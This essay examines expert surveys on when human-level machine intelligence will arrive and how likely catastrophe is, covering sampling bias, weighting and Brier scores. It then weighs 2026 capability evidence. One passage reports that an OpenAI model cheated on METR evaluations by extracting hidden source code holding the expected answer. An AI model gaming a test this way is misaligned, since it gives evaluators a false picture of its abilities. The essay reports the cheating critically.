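The risk of existential catastrophe if HLMI exists can differ from the risk if superintelligence exists. Suppose a respondent thinks that only superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe, and that if HLMI exists, there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever follow and an 8% chance of catastrophe. This implies a 16% chance of catastrophe if superintelligence comes, so reporting the 8% as the risk from superintelligence would halve the respondent's estimate.

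The figures also assume that HLMI will exist at some point, with no deadline. If a respondent gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, and an 18% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it does, their overall probability of a catastrophe from HLMI is about 14%.

#### Means instead of medians

Müller and Bostrom report medians for the questions on timing and superintelligence, but only means for the question on impact. This matters most for the catastrophe figures, where a few very high estimates can raise the mean. If five people answer 0%, 0%, 5%, 25% and 60%, the mean is 18% but the median is 5%. The survey's mean of 18% for catastrophe therefore does not show what a typical respondent believed and is not comparable with the 2008 survey's median of 5% for extinction through AI.

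Bostrom's book uses what *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* calls "renormalized median" responses for this question. These are presumably the medians for the five outcomes, rescaled to add up to 100%.

A summary on the PT-AI conference website gives a third set of figures, with 19% for existential catastrophe and 15% for "on balance bad". Its five percentages add up to 110%, which could not happen if they were averages over all respondents and everyone's answers added up to 100%. Perhaps each average left out people who entered nothing for that outcome. The paper's overall figures add up to 100%, so they are safer to use. The individual answers would settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom said they had put them online, but the PT-AI page for the questionnaire results now contains only a reference to the paper.

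#### What respondents meant by good and bad

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, complained that the question assumed a single "impact on humanity", when people differ about what is good and bad. He also objected that it did not specify a baseline. One respondent might compare a future with HLMI to the present, and another to a future in which humanity faces its other problems without HLMI. The second comparison could make the same future look much better.

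The form did not define "existential catastrophe" either. David Davenport, another respondent whose comments PT-AI published, thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, and wrote that this was "probably a good thing". He compared it to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans. Another respondent could have imagined the same future and called it extremely bad. Bostrom's definition might not settle the disagreement, because it concerns the fate of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines developed from human work.

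## Whose opinions did the surveys capture?

Most of the answers in the two Oxford surveys came from people who had gone to a conference on a related subject and then agreed to fill in a questionnaire. If either decision depends on what a person thinks about AI or catastrophe, the results will differ from the views of the wider field, even if everyone answers carefully. Statisticians call this selection bias when it comes from who is asked, and non-response bias when it comes from who replies.

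The 2008 participants spent four days at a conference on global catastrophes, so they probably considered such catastrophes more likely than most academics did. For example, if 10% of the academics in a field put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and the rest put it at 1%, the average is 1.9%. If the more worried academics are nine times as likely as the others to attend a conference about it, they will make up half the audience, and the average there will be 5.5%.

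The bias is less obvious for AI in particular. Only one of the 21 talks on the 2008 programme was listed as being about AI. The others covered subjects such as asteroids, influenza, nuclear war, insurance and particle physics. If the audience resembled the speakers, most of them knew more about some other danger, so they had no professional reason to exaggerate the risk from AI but also no special knowledge of it.

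Some people may also attend a conference about a risk because they studied it closely and became worried, and they may have better estimates than colleagues who have never thought about it. A survey of other academics would at least have shown how far the participants differed from them, but FHI did not conduct one. Sandberg and Bostrom also give no response rate, so we don't know how many participants ignored the form.

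### Reweighting the 2012–2013 answers

Müller and Bostrom published the second survey's results for each group, so readers can check it more closely. PT-AI and AGI, the two groups of conference participants, supplied 115 of the 170 responses (68%) but made up only 36% of the people invited. Of the conference participants, 58% replied, compared with 16% of the EETN and TOP100 groups combined. Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise the conferences, so the participants knew who was asking. They assumed that most EETN members and TOP100 authors had never heard of them, and thought the response rates reflected this.

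The average answer about the impact of HLMI depends heavily on how much each group counts.

| How the groups count | Existential catastrophe | Either bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 18% | 31% |
| Each group equally | 14% | 28% |
| By number of people invited | 12% | 25% |
| PT-AI and AGI only | 22% | 36% |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 7% | 20% |

Counting the groups equally means taking the simple average of their means, which for catastrophe is (18 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 4 = 14%. Weighting by invitations treats everyone who did not reply as if they would have given their group's average answer. (Weighting the group means by the number of responses gives 17% for catastrophe, not the published 18%. Rounding may explain this, or some people may have skipped the question.)

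The conference groups therefore account for much of the survey's best-known finding about risk. The abstract puts the chance of a bad outcome at about one in three, but the two technical groups put it at one in five. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a later survey, gives separate estimates of the chance of catastrophe, around 20% for people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields and around 7% for ordinary technical researchers.

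The right weighting depends on whose opinion the reader wants. The 7% is the better starting point for what published AI researchers thought, but it comes from only 55 responses. In the TOP100 group, one person changing an answer from 0% to 100% would raise the mean by more than three percentage points.

Reweighting changes the dates less than it changes the estimate for catastrophe. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050 in both EETN and TOP100, so it is also 2050 for the two combined. Leaving out the conference participants moves the date from 2040 to 2050. Measured from 2013, the wait grows by just over a third, while the estimate for catastrophe falls by about three-fifths.

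The conference groups included many technical people. Of all 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their discipline and only 20 gave philosophy. On average, respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9. But the AGI participants had a distinctive outlook. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of them chose whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software), compared with none of the TOP100 authors.

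The AGI participants may also have influenced one another, even though they answered online after their conferences had ended. Beard and colleagues say that collecting answers remotely and anonymously partly addresses this problem, but that many academic and technical communities are so close-knit that their members' judgements may still not be independent.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading experts in AI, by which he means the TOP100 authors. He adds that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect HLMI early, and that the AGI group was the most willing to answer and typically gave the earliest dates. His own larger survey of AI and robotics researchers in 2017 produced later dates than the TOP100 authors had given.

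Walsh's objection is a good reason not to quote 2040 as the view of leading AI researchers. It is a weaker objection to the survey as a whole, because every EETN member had published research on AI and readers can look up the TOP100 results separately. The TOP100 list ranks authors by citations over all years, which favours older researchers. A long citation record is also not evidence of skill at forecasting.

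### The people who did not answer

Of the 549 people invited, 379 did not answer the questionnaire. One of them was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked the ambitions of AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* and had given a keynote talk at the PT-AI conference. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told Müller and Bostrom. He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time.

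If Dreyfus had filled in the form, he would presumably have answered "never" or a very late year, so refusals like his make the published dates earlier. The invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. But it also said that the results would go into a book subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which may have confirmed a sceptic's suspicions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), later made a complaint similar to Dreyfus's about another survey of AI researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

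To find out what the non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. They left out the AGI group because it seemed biased in the opposite direction, and EETN because they had reached its members through a mailing list and could not tell who had replied. The emails produced three more responses, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

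The two TOP100 authors expected HLMI much sooner than the rest of their group. Müller and Bostrom report only how far the new answers differed from the group's figures, so the years given here are calculated from those differences. On average, the two authors gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2015, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. The PT-AI participant's year for a 50% chance was either 2083 or 2103, decades later than that group's median. There are two possible years because the reported differences from the mean and from the median do not agree.

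Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment", but wrote that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. Three replies could hardly have supported it. Even if 70% of the non-respondents expected HLMI later than their group's median, there would be about a 22% chance that at least two of three picked at random had earlier dates.

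The three were not a random sample either. The other 25 ignored a personal appeal, and people who despise the exercise are probably the least likely to respond to one. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates, so the comparison provides no information about the catastrophe estimates, which differed far more between the groups.

Those estimates could have been considerably different if everyone had replied. The TOP100 authors who replied gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. The mean for all 100 would have been about 4% if the other 71 had averaged 2%, and about 17% if they had averaged 20%. The EETN figure is even less reliable, because only about one member in ten replied.

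### What earlier polls found

Other groups answered roughly the same question in earlier polls, so comparing their answers can show how much the results depend on who was surveyed.

| Poll | Respondents | What machines had to do | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence | Show intelligence at adult human level | In about 50 years |
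| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at the Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | In more than 50 years, or never |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Pass the Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 |
| FHI, 2011 | 35 people at an FHI conference | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2050 |

Michie, a well-known AI researcher, published only a brief account of his poll. The percentages that Müller and Bostrom take from his graph add up to 62%, so they may be numbers of people instead. Whether they are percentages or numbers of people, 29% of the answers were 20 years or less, 31% were 50 years and 40% were more than 50. No machine had reached adult human intelligence by 1992, so the most optimistic 29% were wrong.

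Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered considered it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. A takeover is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, and respondents answered in words rather than probabilities. But they were in or near the field and answered 33 years before Bostrom founded FHI, so concern among AI researchers can't be only a result of whom FHI chose to ask.

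The AI@50 audience in 2006 was closer to the mainstream of AI than any conference group in the Oxford surveys. It included many prominent researchers, among them all the living participants of the original 1956 meeting, along with graduate students and a few theoreticians. The voters were very sceptical. Only 23 of the 123 expected machines to reach the standard within 50 years, even though the question asked for the earliest possible date, which should have encouraged early answers.

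However, the same audience answered a related question very differently on the same day. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 49% said within 50 years, including a few who thought we already understood enough, compared with 19% for the other question. Only 21% said never. The two questions are not equivalent, and some people answered only one of them. Even so, the results show that two polls can differ because of what they ask, even if they survey similar people.

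Polls of people with a particular interest in AGI gave earlier dates. At the AGI-09 conference in 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants on paper, without anonymity. The 50% dates were 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test by imitating a human in conversation, and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel prize. The AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, polled three years later, also gave 2040 for HLMI. An informal poll by Bruce Klein in 2007, mostly of AI optimists, had a median between 2030 and 2050.

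In FHI's 2011 conference poll, a quarter of the 50% dates were 2080 or later. Sandberg and Bostrom called the respondents "an already self-selected group" and warned that some had come in groups that probably shared the same views. Philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else did not differ significantly in how good or bad they expected the results of machine intelligence to be, though with 35 respondents the poll could have detected only a large difference. The finding is still slight evidence against Müller and Bostrom's later suggestion that theoretical and technical people differ about the danger, and for the idea that attending such a conference matters more than a person's discipline.

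One of the 2011 questions, whether IBM's Watson would beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was resolved within weeks. The median participant gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning. It won, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.13. A single question is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, but this one gives no sign that the participants overestimated AI.

Selection probably explains part of the pattern in these polls. People who came to talk about AGI mostly gave dates between 2030 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while most of the Dartmouth audience chose dates after 2056 or never. The TOP100 group does not fit this explanation, because they also belonged to the mainstream of AI and their median was 2050. They may have given earlier dates because their question set an easier standard, or the most sceptical of them may not have replied.

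The typical answers were also further away than critics of AI forecasting might expect. Müller and Bostrom mention a tendency for predictions to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The 50% date was 31 years away for the Turing test at AGI-09 and 39 years away in FHI's 2011 poll. The middle answer in 1972 was 50 years.

All four polls took place before the rapid progress in deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data. Even in 2012–2013, few respondents had settled on this approach. They could choose several routes to HLMI, and 48% chose cognitive science, the most popular, while 40% chose neural networks and 36% large datasets. Most respondents who gave dates around the middle of the century were therefore probably not extrapolating from the methods that later drove progress.

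### The 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts and decided to ask a more eminent group. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with a long record of significant contributions to AI. The poll's only question, given in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it.

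Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. According to Walsh, the respondents included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, in an article arguing that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he concluded that the 92.5% who chose a later date or "never" did not believe in the threat.

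Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither was neutral, since the Future of Humanity Institute described Dafoe as one of its research associates and Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll, choosing "more than 25 years". They point out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of their TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined. That could be as few as 15 people, but it is direct evidence of how experts judged the danger.

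They also argue that the two surveys agree about timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date more than 25 years away for just a 50% chance of HLMI, so most people would naturally put superintelligence later than that. They add that a distant danger can still be worth preparing for, and that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

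Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compare this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap. In a response that the magazine added to their article in November 2016, Etzioni agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he still differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details.

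Other evidence supports Dafoe and Russell's main point, that people can expect superintelligence late and still worry about it. In the 2012–2013 survey, the PT-AI group's 50% date for HLMI was only two years earlier than the TOP100 group's, but its mean probability for existential catastrophe was more than twice as high. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) treats AI as an existential threat worth addressing, but predicts HLMI later than AI scientists tend to. It argues for starting research early because the research would take several decades.

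But Dafoe and Russell also overreach when they suggest that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The poll did not ask how sure the Fellows were. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in the next century might have ticked "more than 25 years", and so might someone who was certain it would arrive by 2045. Walsh notes that the results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if Etzioni's question is read as asking by what year HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving, but he thinks the question was too ambiguous, and the answer categories too broad, to support many conclusions.

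A quarter of the Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll said "never" to superintelligence, whereas only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 16.5% for a 90% chance. Superintelligence is a much higher standard than HLMI, which could explain the whole difference. The difference could also arise if people who shared Dreyfus's view mostly ignored the Oxford questionnaire. Etzioni's poll cannot settle this, because 113 of the 193 Fellows did not answer it.

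## Has AI progress kept to the dates they gave?

Fourteen years on, readers can judge one answer in the 2012–2013 survey without waiting for HLMI. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. The form listed 17 options, and respondents ticked between four and five on average. These were the eight most popular options:

| Research approach | Share of respondents |
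|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |

Cognitive science is the study of how people think. Cognitive architectures are programs that combine memory, planning and other faculties, often modelled on the human mind. So the three most popular options all involved finding out how minds or brains work and building machines that work in similar ways. The leading AI systems of 2026 owe more to the next three options, since their developers train very large neural networks on huge datasets, using fast specialised hardware.

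The best evidence for that combination was weeks old when the survey began. In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to recognise what was in a photograph. Their neural network, now known as AlexNet, failed to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics cards, so its success depended on data and hardware as well as the network.

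The PT-AI participants received the questionnaire the following month, probably too soon for most of them to see how much the result would matter. The TOP100 group answered in May 2013, so they had longer to notice it. But Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups' choices, except on whole brain emulation. With only 29 TOP100 responses, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

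Developers later used the same combination on a far larger scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. That is roughly 40 million times as many, or about a fivefold increase every year.

The respondents did better than the ranking suggests. They were naming approaches that might contribute, so ticking cognitive science as well as neural networks was not a mistake. The average option was ticked by 28% of respondents, and neural networks, hardware and datasets were all above that average. Logic-based systems, which had dominated much of early AI, got only 21.3%. However, at most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three of neural networks, hardware and datasets, and the published totals are consistent with nobody having done so.

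Today's methods may also not be enough for HLMI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI work, and 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Only 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. If the majority is right, the Oxford respondents who chose methods not yet known may have made the best choice. That choice already has some support, because Google researchers only introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

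Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. People who favoured neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner than other respondents did. Even if HLMI arrives close to 2040, this would not show that respondents had understood how it would come about.

### The date that has passed

The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022. It did not exist by then. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write fluently on almost any subject but could not do the work of most professions. The 10% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.01.

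The two people who ticked "never" for a 10% chance must have thought the probability would stay below 10%, so they score better than 0.01, but by at most 0.01, since no score is lower than zero. Suppose a reader in 2012 thought the median respondent and a sceptic who gave HLMI no chance by 2022 were equally likely to be right. HLMI did not arrive by 2022, an outcome to which the sceptic gave 100% and the median respondent 90%. The reader should now favour the sceptic by 10 to 9, which raises the sceptic's chance of being right from 50% to about 53%.

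The other 10% dates are also weak evidence of the forecasts' accuracy. The group medians ranged from 2020 for EETN to 2024 for TOP100, and all passed without HLMI. The year 2030 will be a stronger test for the two TOP100 respondents who answered only after a personal appeal. On average, they gave HLMI a 90% chance by then, a forecast that will score 0.81 if HLMI has not arrived by the end of that year.

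### Does any system meet the definition?

The questionnaire defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions" at or above the level of "a typical human". Whether HLMI has arrived since 2022 depends on whether the systems of late 2026 meet that definition, and almost every part of its wording affects the answer.

The definition describes a single machine, and one system can now do many kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes software, drafts legal documents and designs circuit boards. But companies sometimes use several systems to get their most impressive results. That same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a more capable internal model produced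 the proof and Astra helped to formalise and verify it, so the achievement does not show what Astra could do alone.

#### How long a task can AI complete?

Professions consist of tasks, many of which take days or weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level, usually 50% or 80%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the longest horizon at 80% success grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

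Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by the summer of 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments planning for a slow arrival of AGI should revise their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, which on this trend is only a few months away.

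The measurements have become less dependable as the models have improved. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's horizon estimate for the model depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated such attempts. An employee who finished an assignment this way would not be doing the job, so these runs ought to count as failures for the purposes of HLMI.

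A bigger difficulty is that METR has mostly tested work that a computer can check. Developers improve their models by rewarding them for correct solutions, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most professions involve work that needs judgement, such as when a manager decides which problem deserves attention.

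Naam argues that the horizons are badly misleading about everyday work, citing figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. On real research tasks, models achieved an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

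Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which probably reflects how much messier real assignments are than test questions.

Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close such a gap quickly, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take just over two years at one doubling every 3.6 months. His more important claim is therefore that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but if he is right, extrapolating METR's trend will give dates for HLMI that are too early.

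#### Results on paid work

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a more direct test of professional work. It consists of assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They judged the best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert or better in just under half of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

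The latest figures come from a different version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This is OpenAI's own result, and the 6.2-point gain doesn't show whether the model matches a typical consultant.

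Results also depend heavily on how much of a job the test covers. In October 2025, a month after OpenAI introduced GDPval, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 complete projects from freelance workers in fields such as architecture, game design and video. The best AI agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure doesn't reflect their current ability. But models were already close to experts on GDPval that autumn, which shows that a machine can match professionals on well-specified assignments and still fail at nearly all of their larger projects.

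By September 2026 the best models were completing a large share of longer office tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work on a computer, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*. IBTimes UK reports that on a test of financial analysis using real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. These scores don't establish whether a model is as good as a typical human, because that depends on how typical workers would do on the same tasks.

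#### Ability and adoption

The word "can" refers to ability, so HLMI could exist before many employers used it. Firms might hold back because of cost, legal liability or habit, so slow adoption is weak evidence that HLMI is absent. Adoption within AI companies is better evidence, because their staff have access to the most capable models, know how to use them and have strong reasons to hand over as much work as possible.

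METR spent eleven weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI to develop its next models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. But people still controlled the research and mainly used AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

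Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The disagreement matters for the forecast because, if AI is already doubling the speed of AI research, later progress could be faster than the trend since 2012 suggests. But Anthropic still needs people to run its research, despite having unreleased models, expert users and a strong incentive to automate. That is evidence that AI has not yet met the HLMI standard in at least this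 profession.

#### Which professions count?

Even a machine that could do every job at a computer might not be able to do "most human professions". In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used surveys of what different occupations involve to estimate that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. The estimate includes most jobs in finance and company management but excludes jobs that involve operating machinery or working outdoors. It is a rough guide to how much work a machine without a body could do, and it is well short of half.

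A machine that could do only that 37% of jobs would also need to do about a fifth of the remaining 63% to reach half of all jobs. Dingel and Neiman found that fewer jobs can be done from home in poorer countries, so in most of the world the machine would need to do a larger share of the remaining jobs. The 37% may also overstate what the machine could do, because people who work from home may still need to win a client's trust or visit an office occasionally.

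Counting professions instead of workers could change the result, because a common manual job would count no more than a rare office job. In everyday English, "profession" also often means an occupation that requires long training, such as law or accountancy. If respondents understood it that way, more of the work is cognitive, and a machine without a body might qualify as HLMI. Dingel and Neiman's estimate therefore rules out HLMI without robots only if "most professions" means the jobs that most people do.

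If it does mean that, robotics is the main obstacle. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out in November 2026 that no car could yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Some people replied that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, and that the teenager had 17 years of training before the first lesson. Both objections are fair, but driving is only one physical job. A plumber or a nurse has to handle unfamiliar objects in cramped and changing surroundings, and the success of driverless taxis is little evidence that a robot can do that.

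#### How good is a typical human?

One expert could not say what a "typical human" was, and Müller and Bostrom had to persuade them to answer anyway. The phrase is more naturally read as a typical member of the profession, such as a typical lawyer or doctor. Taken literally, it could mean anyone picked at random, and today's models would then easily pass in many professions, because most people can't draft a contract or diagnose an illness. But that is an odd reading of the definition, since a typical person does not practise those professions at all.

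That standard is still lower than the one in GDPval, whose human experts averaged 14 years' experience. A model that does worse than such an expert might be as good as an average member of the profession, but it would need to be that good across the whole job. If a model writes better reports than most consultants but can't be trusted to notice when a client has asked the wrong question, a firm can use it to help a consultant but not to replace one.

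Müller and Bostrom thought HLMI would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test. AGI Society notes that earlier GPT models already provide evidence on this test. Passing it would not show that a machine is HLMI, because a machine can be convincing in conversation without being able to do most jobs.

### The dispute over whether human-level AI is here

Some industry leaders say that AGI has already arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created around then, perhaps with that model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He also said that in his personal view "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

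Their best evidence is that Astra can cope with problems it has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so Astra has to explore each environment and work out the goal. ARC Prize, which organises the test, recorded a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This undermines an old objection that such models can only repeat what they have learned.

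However, AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or gave a test for it. Both also lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. ARC Prize itself cautions that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI, because its puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most workplaces. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, answered Huang by citing a test of ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would accept success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence.

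Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI has shifted since it was a technical term. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's researchers define it mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the Oxford definition of HLMI. They find that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but that people who share a definition and the same information still reach very different conclusions.

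The Cybernews poll in October gives some idea of how many researchers agree with Huang. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Such a system need not do physical work or be able to carry out most professions, so some who answered "yes" might still say that HLMI does not exist. The poll's respondents, like the Oxford ones, were a small group who chose to take part.

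Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ten months earlier, he thought it could be five to ten years away. His company also sells AI, but he said in an April interview that models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks and still make basic reasoning mistakes. These weaknesses matter in most professions. A new employee might be worse than Astra in the first week but know the firm's customers, habits and past mistakes after a year, whereas a model whose knowledge doesn't update has to start again from written notes.

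In November the debate turned to superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since the 19th century. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or offering other evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The proof was still unverified when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence "is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

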